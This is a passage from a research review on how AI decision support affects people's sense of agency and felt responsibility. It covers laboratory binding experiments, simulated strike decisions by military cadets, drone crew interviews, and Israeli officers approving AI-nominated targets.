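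Outside the laboratory, people who use AI every day often say it makes them more capable. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users most commonly reported a greater sense of personal agency, and many kept using chatbots after serious errors. One business owner continued even though her chatbot had failed to produce an investor presentation, leaving her ten hours to make it herself.

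These reports are compatible with the findings on autopilots. Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to shape the world, which they distinguish from a feeling of control over particular actions. Someone can believe a chatbot has advanced their career and still feel that they hardly wrote the emails it drafted. Daily users are also likely to be people the software has helped.

An officer who approves targets has less opportunity to gain a sense of agency from good performance than someone playing a computer game. The player sees at once whether the dot has reached the box, but after a strike the officer may not learn for weeks who was in the building, if at all. The officer also makes a single decision, while the player makes many small movements that software can subtly improve. The autopilot experiment is closer to the officer's situation in both respects, despite its weaknesses.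 But if a unit measures success by the number of targets approved, software that supplies more targets could make officers feel more effective.

### Imposed choices and displayed confidence

Pagliari and colleagues argue that systems should explain their decisions. They expect explanations to strengthen users' sense of agency and so make the systems more acceptable. One easy way to explain a decision is to display a number that shows how confident the system is.

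In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) tested 40 people and included 34 of them in the analysis. A cloud of dots drifted left or right across a screen among other dots that moved at random. Participants had to avoid the cloud by pressing the correct arrow key. On some trials they saw "You choose" and picked the arrow themselves. On others they saw "The system chooses" and had to press the arrow the computer had selected, even if they thought it was wrong.

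On half the trials, the screen also showed the system's confidence in its answer. The researchers varied how often the system was right, so that on average it was worse than the participants, about as good, or better. A sound followed each key press. Participants estimated the delay between the two, then learned whether the answer was correct. The table shows average binding. The figures for displayed confidence are derived from the other averages in the paper.

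| | Person chooses | Machine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 121 ms | 156 ms |
| Confidence shown | About 153 ms | About 147 ms |

When no confidence was displayed, binding was stronger for imposed choices than for free ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the autopilot experiment and most of the experiments on orders. When confidence was displayed, free and imposed choices did not differ significantly. The difference shrank mainly because binding was stronger on free-choice trials, so displayed confidence did not reverse a loss caused by imposed choices.

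Vantrepotte and colleagues say that people's sense of agency increased when the system was explained more. However, the overall difference in binding with and without displayed confidence (about 150 versus 138 ms) was not significant. They cite two earlier experiments in which people's sense of agency increased when a system announced its intentions or its confidence, so the idea doesn't depend on this result alone.

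Binding also depended on how often the system was right, but again in a direction that is hard to reconcile with a feeling of control. When the system showed its confidence, binding averaged 184 ms with the least reliable system and 121 ms with the most reliable. When it did not, reliability made no significant difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues had expected stronger binding with a poor system, because people have to put more effort into a task when they can't depend on the machine. If they are right, binding in this task reflects effort at least as much as authorship.

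Participants found the most reliable system the most useful and satisfying, although binding was weakest with it. This fits poorly with the proposal that a stronger sense of agency makes a system acceptable. The researchers did not ask for ratings of agency, because they worried that people would adjust their later opinions of the system to match. Without those ratings, there is no way to tell whether participants felt more in control when binding was stronger.

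Participants had to press the system's arrow even when they disagreed with it, so they never decided whether to accept a recommendation, which is what the captain is supposed to do.

On the trials most like decision support, participants saw the system's confidence and then chose for themselves. They evidently used the advice, since seeing the system's confidence made their choices more accurate when the system was highly reliable. Binding was about 32 ms stronger on these trials than when they chose without this information. The paper reports no direct test of that difference, and the only penalty for a mistake was a red cross on the screen. Even so, the experiment showed no sign that advice weakens binding when people remain free to reject it.

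Displaying a system's confidence may still be a poor remedy if it changes how people feel without changing what they can do. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that giving operators an illusion of control raises ethical questions, which they would weigh against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. An officer who sees "87%" beside a target might feel better informed, but the number gives no new grounds for refusing unless the officer knows what evidence it is based on and how often such numbers are wrong.

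### Robots as instructors and partners

Researchers have also compared instructions from a robot with instructions from a person. In one experiment, 60 people pressed a left or right key to produce a tone. Sometimes they chose the key themselves, and sometimes either a person or Zora, a small humanoid robot, told them which one to press. Binding and ratings of control were higher when people chose for themselves. Instructions from the robot and from the person had about the same effect.

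That result fits the evidence that orders weaken the sense of agency mainly by removing the choice. But the person giving instructions in this experiment had no special authority, and the key presses harmed nobody, so obeying a robot might still differ from obeying someone with authority, such as a colonel.

Sharing a task with a robot can also reduce people's sense of agency. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, link this reduction to seeing the robot as something with intentions. In a balloon game from this line of research, players had to stop a balloon inflating before it burst, and they lost fewer points the longer they waited. On some trials, a small robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon. When players stopped it themselves, they rated their control lower if Cozmo could have stopped it,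 even though Cozmo had done nothing on those trials.

In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, a more humanlike machine seemed to have the opposite effect. Twenty-eight people shared a reaction task with another person, a humanoid robot or a bare servomotor, and estimated the delays between actions and their effects. Binding dropped sharply with the servomotor, both for participants' own actions and for their partner's. The results may disagree because one experiment used ratings and the other used binding. The tasks also differed, since a player in the balloon game could leave the job to the robot, whereas each partner in the reaction task had its own signals to answer.

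Results for computer partners without a body are no more consistent. Woolford and Suzuki found that students who shared control of a cursor showed similar binding with a computer and with a human partner. They describe an earlier experiment in which binding was weaker with the computer, even when participants believed the computer was a person.

All these machines either gave people instructions or acted alongside them. Few experiments have measured binding when an AI only gives advice, apart from work with officer cadets on simulated strikes.

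### Overseers with six, four, two or one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked participants directly how responsible they felt. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant oversaw an autonomous delivery drone by watching ten 40-second videos of its flights. In every video something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and control passed to the participant. The screen then showed six possible actions, including landing the drone or flying higher, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

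A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, so participants could no longer select them. The number of available actions was six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), explains that the researchers used a short list of actions instead of full flight controls so that people with no drone experience could do the task.

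On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Faas and colleagues then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants with one available action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also saw less of a causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions.

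Participants given only one action made better and faster decisions than the other groups because the AI had already removed every wrong answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. In this task, the AI improved safety only when it left people with no real choice, which was also when they felt least responsible.

The responsibility did not clearly move to anyone else. Participants' views of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that the same was true of the AI, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. The chance condition of the 2018 experiment on commanders had a similar result.

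Participants answered only one question about the simulated drone crash, after it had happened. Those who had only one action available had good reason to deny responsibility, but participants in the other groups could not have prevented the last crash either. They felt more responsible because they had picked an action and could not know that every action would fail, much like the spectators who believe they chose the magician's card.

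Participants with only one available action could still refuse it, and did so in 22 of about 700 decisions. People in the other groups rejected all their available actions even less often. Refusing did nothing to save the drone, so Faas and colleagues regard it as a "pseudo-choice". An officer who can approve or reject a single proposed target has the same two options, but rejecting the target can save a life.

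Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to add worthless options just to keep people feeling responsible. For example, the designer of a targeting system could do this by listing a second building beside the one the software recommends. The officer using the system would then feel more responsible for the strike but be no better able to prevent a wrong one.

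## Simulated strike decisions with machine advice

Unlike the overseers of the delivery drone, the officer cadets in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) made decisions about lives. With help from software, they decided whether to launch simulated attacks that might kill soldiers on their own side. Two of the researchers had earlier studied how cadets respond to human orders. In this experiment the cadets could ignore the machine, as officers formally can when they receive a target nomination. The experiment was a pilot to test the method, but it measured both binding and felt responsibility, which few studies of machine advice have done.

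### Eight deaths or five

Thirty-one cadets in their third or fourth year at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. They had already studied some of the law of armed conflict. On each trial, a laptop showed a grid of 2,500 squares representing a radar display. A hundred light-grey squares each marked a group of ten allied soldiers. On two thirds of the trials, one white square marked an enemy. The cadets had up to 15 seconds to press one key to attack or another to hold back. They then pressed again to confirm or change their choice.

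If participants left an enemy alone, he would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but could kill allies close to him. The risk of death was 0.50 for allies in the squares next to the enemy and fell by 0.10 with each ring of squares further out, reaching 0.10 in the fifth ring and zero beyond it. In the morally hard trials, 10, 20 or 30 allies stood within these five rings. The other trials had no enemy or no allies at risk.

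Each cadet completed 45 trials at each of three levels of help. At the lowest level, clicking on the enemy drew a blue outline around the danger zone. At the middle level, a 12-step colour scale also showed how dangerous an attack would be for allies, from yellow to red. At the highest level, the cadets had the outline and a yes-or-no recommendation in place of the scale. The software recommended whichever choice had the lower expected number of allied deaths, though the cadets did not know how it worked this out:

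expected deaths from attacking = allies at risk × probability of death

Suppose 20 allies are in the second ring, where the risk is 0.40. Attacking would kill 20 × 0.40 = 8 of them on average, while holding back would cost 5 lives, so the software recommends against the attack. If the same 20 allies were in the fourth ring, the expected loss would be 4, and it would recommend attacking. There were 15 possible combinations:

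| Allies at risk | Risk 0.50 | Risk 0.40 | Risk 0.30 | Risk 0.20 | Risk 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 deaths | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 deaths | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 15 deaths | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Attacking is better in seven of these cases, worse in seven, and no different in one. Someone who always followed the arithmetic would therefore attack on about half of the hard trials, and the cadets attacked on 54%.

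Salatino and colleagues predicted more attacks at higher levels of help, reasoning that people who feel less responsible attack more readily. They found no significant effect. But the task was unlikely to confirm their prediction, because the software recommended attacking on only about half of the hard trials, and cadets who followed it would have attacked about as often as they already did.

The recommendation did not clearly improve decisions either. Across all trials, the cadets made the choice with the lower expected loss 94.1% of the time with only the blue outline, 92.6% with the colour scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the colour scale and the recommendation was significant. Salatino and colleagues conclude that the software changed the cadets' moral choices, but these averages include the easy trials, where almost everyone chose correctly. The software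 also always recommended the choice with the lower expected loss, so cadets who obeyed it would have made the same choices as cadets who calculated the losses themselves.

### Lower ratings, unchanged binding

A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms after the cadets confirmed each choice, and they estimated the delay. After each block of 45 trials, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

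| Help from the software | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Outline of the danger zone | 84 |
| Outline and risk scale | 72 |
| Outline and yes-or-no recommendation | 59 |

Felt responsibility was significantly lower with either the scale or the recommendation than with the outline alone. Nearly half of the total drop appeared with the scale, which only gave information. The scale combined the number of allies with their distance from the enemy, a calculation the cadets otherwise had to make themselves. A "decision support" system may therefore make its users feel less responsible even if it makes no recommendation.

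Binding, however, did not differ significantly between the three levels of help (p = .495). Salatino and colleagues suggest the levels may have been too similar to affect it. Binding may also have been the wrong measure, since the software helped only with the choice. In the autopilot experiment, where both measures changed, the machine also took over some of the participants' physical actions. The study had only 31 cadets and no Bayes factor, so the result is weak evidence that advice does not affect binding.

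The ratings also have problems. As in the autopilot experiment, every participant went through every level and may have exaggerated the differences. Salatino and colleagues don't report whether they varied the order of the blocks. If the recommendation always came last, boredom could have lowered the final rating. The cadets also rated only themselves, so we don't know whether they thought the machine had taken on the responsibility they gave up. Faas and colleagues did ask about this in the delivery-drone experiment, and participants who had a choice attributed responsibility to themselves, the AI and its developer.

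Even with the recommendation, the cadets felt mostly responsible. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average ratings would be about 92 with the outline and 79 with the recommendation, a drop of 13 points. In a 2016 study by Caspar and colleagues, felt responsibility was 52 points lower under orders than in free choices. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but advice that people can reject seems to reduce their felt responsibility much less than an order does.

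### Weaker binding when the choice was hard

Binding was weakest in the morally hard trials, averaging 119 ms when allies were at risk, compared with 147 ms when an attack was safe and 146 ms when there was no enemy. Salatino and colleagues had expected it to be stronger in the hard trials, because an earlier experiment had found that a moral context increased binding.

They suggest that people take less credit for bad outcomes than for good ones, so the cadets may have distanced themselves from choices that could kill allies. They also mention earlier evidence that young cadets have a weak sense of agency, but a weak sense of agency can't explain why the same cadets showed less binding on some trials than on others. The difference may simply reflect attention. The hard choices took 4.6 seconds on average, about twice as long as the choices with no allies at risk, and some cadets may still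 have been thinking about them when they had to judge the delay.

A mistake in the computer program makes this result even less certain. The program used each delay 15 times in every block but shuffled the delays across all 45 trials, so one type of trial could get more long delays than another. The researchers then calculated binding as if the average delay were 500 ms for every type. Suppose the 15 hard trials in a block included six delays of 800 ms, five of 500 ms and four of 200 ms. The true average would be 540 ms, and a cadet who judged every delay perfectly would score 500 − 540 = −40 ms instead of zero, so binding would seem 40 ms weaker than it was.

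Unless the program gave every cadet the same sequence, such imbalances should mostly cancel out across 31 cadets and three blocks, so they probably don't account for the whole difference. Subtracting each estimate from the actual delay on that trial would show whether they do. The mistake does not affect the comparison between levels of help, because every block contained each delay equally often.

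### Four seconds to decide

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the pilot, corrected two of its weaknesses. The attacks could now harm civilians and infrastructure as well as allies, and participants rated their responsibility after every decision. The 36 participants were cadets and officers from the same academy. They decided, with or without a recommendation from an AI, whether to attack a group of enemies, and had either 15 or 4 seconds to do so. After each choice they saw a picture of its outcome, good or bad, and then gave their rating on the same scale from −100 to 100.

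| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small for a 200-point scale. The drop with AI was about a quarter as large as the drop between the pilot's lowest and highest levels of help. Time pressure had its largest effect in the morally hard trials, where the average fell from 73.8 to 70.3.

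Salatino and colleagues had predicted that people would rely more on the AI when rushed, and they interpret the lower ratings under time pressure as support for this. The ratings can't show it, because they combine rushed decisions made with and without the AI, and anyone who has four seconds to decide has less control over the decision. The researchers also don't report how often participants took the AI's advice. The only effect they report on attacks is from the type of trial. Participants attacked on 96% of trials when an attack was clearly justified, 2% when it clearly was not, and 60% when the choice was morally hard.

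The participants also knew how each attack had turned out when they rated it. Salatino and colleagues do not separate the ratings by outcome, so participants may have reported less responsibility for failures than for successes. The researchers did not measure binding in this experiment, so only the pilot provides evidence that binding stays the same when software helps people decide. In both Belgian experiments, people reported less responsibility for a simulated strike when they had this help.

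### Advice that changes the decision

Other researchers have tested whether machine advice changes military choices, but they did not measure people's sense of agency over the resulting decisions or how responsible they felt for them.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that machine advice had a large influence on simulated strike decisions. Participants flew 12 simulated drone missions. In each, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. After a robot gave its assessment, participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

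The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. It could not analyse the images at all, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Students in a laboratory (135) | Adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
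| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no significant difference in the laboratory. Online, people changed their identifications almost as often with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box (65%) as with a talking humanoid (68%). Military software has no face or gestures, so this result is more relevant to targeting than the use of robots might suggest.

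Holbrook and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as overtrust. Deferring to the robot was certainly harmful, but it was more reasonable than that term suggests. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and, in the online experiment, rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so the results do not show that this trust is specific to machines.

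Participants were more willing to change their first answer when it was "enemies" than when it was "civilians". Bad advice in this task was therefore more likely to stop a justified strike than to cause a wrongful one, although it did both.

Students who changed their identification to match the robot's were no more confident afterwards (48%) than before (49%). Acting on an uncertain answer might weaken someone's feeling of having made the decision, but confidence is different from agency, because a person can doubt that a building contains enemies and still feel that they chose to bomb it.

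People were much better at resisting bad advice when they could check it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that appeared to come from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could still see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

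In those rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI on 3.9% of all trials, including those on which the advice was right, and the public did so on 9%. For trials on which the advice was wrong, a statistical model that allowed for other differences between the groups estimated the rates at about 8% and 18%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped. The cadets also identified aircraft more accurately in practice (77% correct, compared with 52% for the public), but the difference in following wrong advice remained when the model took this into account.

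Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI on 44% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of machines. The researchers counted cadets as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the number of trials suggests that the count included rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

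*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides clearer evidence of distrust. Its researchers built a replica of a real military targeting system. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reposted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

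Shereshevsky reports no evidence that participants deferred too readily to the machine and warns against relying too much on a single study. The comparison with human officers does not show how often people would accept a machine's mistakes, since someone can trust an analyst more than a program and still approve most of the program's proposals.

These findings may differ from those of Holbrook and colleagues because the West Point cadets could look at the aircraft again, while participants in the drone missions had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's advice. If this is right, the outcome of a target nomination depends heavily on whether the officer has the material and the time to check it. B., the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target, would have been closer to the situation of the drone participants. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of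 such hurried decisions were probably wrong, and attribute the army's use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that its commanders accepted.

### Changing people's minds about whom to save

Advice can also influence moral priorities. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American cadets during a three-month course in a simulated command centre. Each cadet worked with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

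At the end, the cadets answered a written dilemma about a war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths. After their first answer, they read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths and answered again. They then read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and gave a final answer.

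Thirty cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation. The proportion who did so was almost the same with a robot adviser (49%) as with a human one (48%), although the human group was too small to rule out a moderate difference. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and one was less so. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts, but almost all the changes were in the direction of the latest recommendation.

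Few cadets said they had done what the assistant told them. Most gave moral reasons, such as limiting deaths or protecting people who had not signed up to fight. Several were suspicious of the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how the cadets weighed these considerations. The cadets may instead have changed their answers first and found reasons afterwards. Either way, a few lines of advice had changed their answers, and they presented the new answers as their own.

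This is almost the opposite of the result in the Belgian pilot, where a recommendation barely affected the cadets' choices but coincided with a clear drop in felt responsibility. In the American study, a recommendation changed nearly half of the answers, and the cadets explained them much as they might have explained any moral decision. Tossell and colleagues did not ask how responsible the cadets felt, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it gives a reason not to treat felt responsibility as a measure of influence, since an officer might feel less responsible even when the software did not affect the decision, or fully responsible for a choice it had influenced.

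### What changes when nobody dies

Simulated strikes are closer than the experiments on orders to the work of an officer who approves targets, but all these participants knew that their choices would kill nobody. Agents in the experiments on orders gave real shocks.

The Belgian pilot study did not even depict harm. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that the display was schematic, that the cadets never learned how many people had died, and that they did not see the victims as individuals. The tone also sounded whether or not a cadet attacked. Binding in this experiment therefore concerned a key press and a tone, and is weak evidence of how closely the cadets connected themselves with a death.

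The responsibility ratings are more relevant but not specific enough. Each rating covered 45 decisions, two thirds of them easy, and the cadets may have been thinking mainly of the easy ones. The question was about responsibility for their decisions, which a cadet could accept in full while feeling nothing about the grey squares. The people at risk were also allies, and five people were certain to die if the cadet held back. An officer considering a nominated target usually has to think about civilians and can rarely know what will happen if the target is rejected.

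Real deaths could weaken or strengthen the effect of advice. Someone who has killed a bystander may feel so responsible that the software's part hardly matters. Or the software may matter more, because they have a much stronger reason to share the blame. Experiments in which nobody dies can't show which is more likely.

Participants took the simulations seriously in some respects. The Belgian cadets took longer over hard choices, and the people tested by Holbrook and colleagues were reluctant to change an identification from civilians to enemies. This care doesn't mean that they experienced the decisions as killing, since chess players also think longer before a difficult sacrifice.

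The setting also differed from a real operation, because no commander was waiting for the Belgian cadets to approve more targets and nobody would question them for rejecting one. The cadets finished after 135 trials, while an officer might review nominations every day for months and get used to it. Apart from the Israeli military personnel and the officers in the second Belgian experiment, the participants in these studies were cadets, students or other civilians, who are unlikely to have approved a real strike.

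The direction of the change in ratings is probably the most transferable result. Ratings fell in both Belgian experiments, which used different displays and different potential victims, and a drop makes sense because a person who has help with a judgement does less of the judging. The size of the drop is less transferable, since it was about four times as large in one experiment as in the other.

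The Israeli experiments came closest to real working conditions, with a replica of the software and participants from a military that uses such systems. The abstract and Shereshevsky's account describe participants' trust and willingness to approve strikes, but not how responsible they felt. Researchers could ask officers using the same replica how responsible they feel after each approval, before they learn the result. They could also include nominations with errors that a careful officer could detect, to see whether officers who feel less responsible miss more of them.

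## What people who carry out strikes report

Unlike cadets in a simulation, people who have taken part in real strikes can describe how it felt when somebody died. American drone crews have killed people from thousands of miles away, but software did not nominate their targets. A few Israeli intelligence officers have described approving targets that software nominated. American chaplains and ethicists have only predicted how AI will affect soldiers.

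### Drone crews who had killed

*Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (Sixta Rinehart, 2026) describes the two-person crew that operates an American Reaper drone. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon once authorised. The sensor operator, who may have joined straight from school, runs the cameras and the laser and often guides the missile to its target. The aircraft typically responds about two seconds after the pilot's command. After a strike, the crew flies the drone back to inspect the result through cameras that can show it as if from ten feet away.

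If distance and machinery were enough to remove the sense of agency, these crews should feel very little of it. In the game where students steered a dot, a delay of 0.4 seconds was enough to make them report less control.

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both fighters and drones, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons. All of them had killed people with Predator or Reaper drones.

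| Response to the first strike | Share of crew members |
|---|---|
| Any emotional response | 74% |
| Positive emotions, such as pride or excitement | 57% |
| Negative emotions, such as sadness or anger | 32% |
| Negative emotions lasting more than 48 hours | 9% |
| Any emotional, social or cognitive response | 94% |

Campo emphasizes the last figure most, but it is the vaguest. One of the questions behind it was about people's sense of "mission accomplishment", so a crew member who felt only satisfaction with the work could count as having had a response. The emotions are more informative. More than a fifth of the crew members had good and bad feelings about the same event, often happiness that the mission had succeeded and remorse that someone had died. Pride and remorse both suggest that crew members saw the killing as partly their own doing.

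Their behaviour also suggests that they feel responsible for strikes. Twenty-two of them, over a third of those Campo asked, had delayed or refused a strike because something did not feel right. About 4% had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of these had tried to hide it from their superiors. They would have had little reason to delay or avoid a strike if they had expected to feel like bystanders.

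When Campo asked respondents whether the distance made them feel mentally disconnected, 84% said they were engaged. Campo came to suspect that some of the others had misunderstood the question and were complaining about having no chance to plan missions with the troops they supported. All but one of those who said they felt disconnected still reported some psychological response to their first kill.

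Neal Scheuneman, a retired sensor operator, described watching a man for weeks or months, seeing him play with his children, then killing him and watching the burial. "You are remote but also very much connected," he said in a press investigation excerpted in Hot Air's *The casualties at the other end of the drone kill* (2022). According to *The War You Never Leave* (2025), the former airman Michael Haas told a reporter that crews made up colourful language for their targets and later struggled with numbness and guilt.

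The military news site Task & Purpose said Campo's work showed that drone crews feel the emotional impact of combat just as pilots of manned planes do. Campo interviewed only drone crews, so his data can't support that comparison. A few of them had previously flown fighters or bombers, and none of these former pilots felt disconnected, but they also reported the fewest negative reactions of any group.

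### Why distress is an uncertain guide to authorship

Unlike Campo's interviews, studies of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) allow a comparison with other troops. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. The rate among deployed combat troops is typically 10% to 18%.

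Xue and colleagues give three possible reasons for the lower rate of PTSD. Remote work may protect people from some of the horrors of combat, operators may hide their symptoms for fear of stigma, or they may not qualify for the diagnosis because their own lives were not in danger. None of these reasons depends on whether operators feel that they killed someone. A drone pilot can feel entirely responsible for a death without developing PTSD, which soldiers can also develop after surviving a bombardment in which they harmed nobody.

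Moral injury seems more relevant to the sense of agency. It is the lasting harm people can suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. But it doesn't always imply a sense of agency, because it can come from witnessing alone. Sixta Rinehart writes that drone crews sometimes see sexual assaults or domestic violence on their screens, and that watching without being able to intervene can lead to helplessness, guilt and despair.

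Rates of moral injury are also hard to find. Sixta Rinehart cites an estimate of 5% to 25% for soldiers in general and gives none for drone crews. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* covers 41 Israeli drone operators screened for PTSD, depression and anxiety, but compares them only with one another.

Xue and colleagues report that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame, and ruminate more, than those who only do surveillance, although rates of PTSD may not differ. Both groups can see people die on a screen, so the extra guilt plausibly comes from causing a death. The evidence is preliminary, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as training or how often they see a death.

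Campo also compared the crews' pilots with their sensor operators. The sensor operators had the higher rate on 14 of his 15 measures of negative response, though he reports a statistically significant difference on only one. He had expected the drone pilots to react worse, because British doctors in the Second World War found that pilots had more mental breakdowns than other airmen and attributed this to the pilots' greater responsibility.

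Sensor operators may feel more strongly that they caused a death because they guide the missile in. They also tend to be younger and less experienced. Support from colleagues seems to matter as well, since crew members in squadrons that didn't usually socialise after missions were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after their first strike. Because so many things influence distress, nobody can infer from it how strongly a person felt that they had caused a killing.

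The crews' accounts are still good evidence that distance and technology don't necessarily remove the sense of having killed someone. One explanation is that the cameras undo the effect of distance. *The Distance Paradox*, an article published by the Royal Air Force, describes how physical and psychological distance grew together as weapons gained range, but argues that Reaper crews see the people they target in intimate detail.

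That fits Scheuneman's account but not Campo's data. Crews who had tracked a target for a long time before the strike reacted much like those who had not, and high-definition video made no difference either. Reactions were most common when a strike caused or nearly caused collateral damage, or when friendly troops were in danger. The stakes and what went wrong seem to have mattered more than how long the crew had watched.

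An officer who approves a target from a list might not fly the aircraft, guide the missile or see the result. The drone crews' experience shows that working through a screen from several thousand miles away is not enough to stop people feeling responsible for a death, but it doesn't show how responsible they feel when software proposes the target.

### Israeli officers who approved AI-nominated targets

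In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported what it was like to do that job. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and, according to Common Dreams, had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The Guardian's report drew on the same sources, so it does not independently confirm his.

One officer told the Guardian, according to The Conversation, that Lavender made it easier to strike so many targets because "the machine did it coldly". The officer may have meant that the killings felt less like his or her own acts. But the officer could also have trusted a machine without emotions more than angry or grieving colleagues, or been relieved of an unpleasant task. An officer who thought the machine's choices were fairer than a person's might even find it easier to accept responsibility for them.

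B.'s remark about having "zero added value" more clearly expresses a weak judgement of agency, because B. thought the result would have been much the same had B. not been involved. It does not show how responsible B. felt, since someone who had no control can still feel strongly responsible, like Williams's lorry driver.

The officers' instructions could explain much of what they described. According to a summary in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. The officers might have felt just as superfluous if human analysts had compiled the lists and the army had given them the same approval and 20 seconds to check each name.

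Callous language is also weak evidence of what the software did. +972 Magazine quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who referred to "garbage targets", on whom the army did not want to waste expensive bombs. But Sixta Rinehart lists "bug splat" as a drone warfare term for people a strike has just killed, and that term doesn't depend on AI nominating anyone.

The Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently. This is a rule, and the officers were describing practice, so both accounts could be accurate. If most officers followed the rule, they had more control than B. described.

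### The war with Iran

The American strikes on Iran in 2026 probably gave many more people experience of approving targets with software's help, but public statements about AI targeting have tended not to address their sense of agency. The witnesses in Oliverio's report on the September 2026 hearing discussed whether human approval ensures control. In Task & Purpose, the retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, distinguishes AI that supports the process leading to a strike from AI that controls it.

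None of these statements describes what an officer feels when approving a target. It is unclear whether anyone who approved such targets in the war with Iran has spoken publicly about how responsible they felt. Those still serving have good reasons not to, since the details may be classified and some strikes may come under investigation.

### What chaplains expect

In September 2026 some chaplains from US Army Europe and Africa attended a small conference on AI and its moral and spiritual effects on soldiers. According to Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, the training covered the dissociation of flying drones through first-person video. It also covered the possibility that automated systems will in the future leave soldiers less time to consider the moral consequences of their actions.

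Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, told Campbell that one could imagine moral injury arising from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". For example, an officer might officially answer for a strike they had no real chance to prevent. Kirkpatrick also said it was still an open question whether AI increases moral injury, and that the military needed more research.

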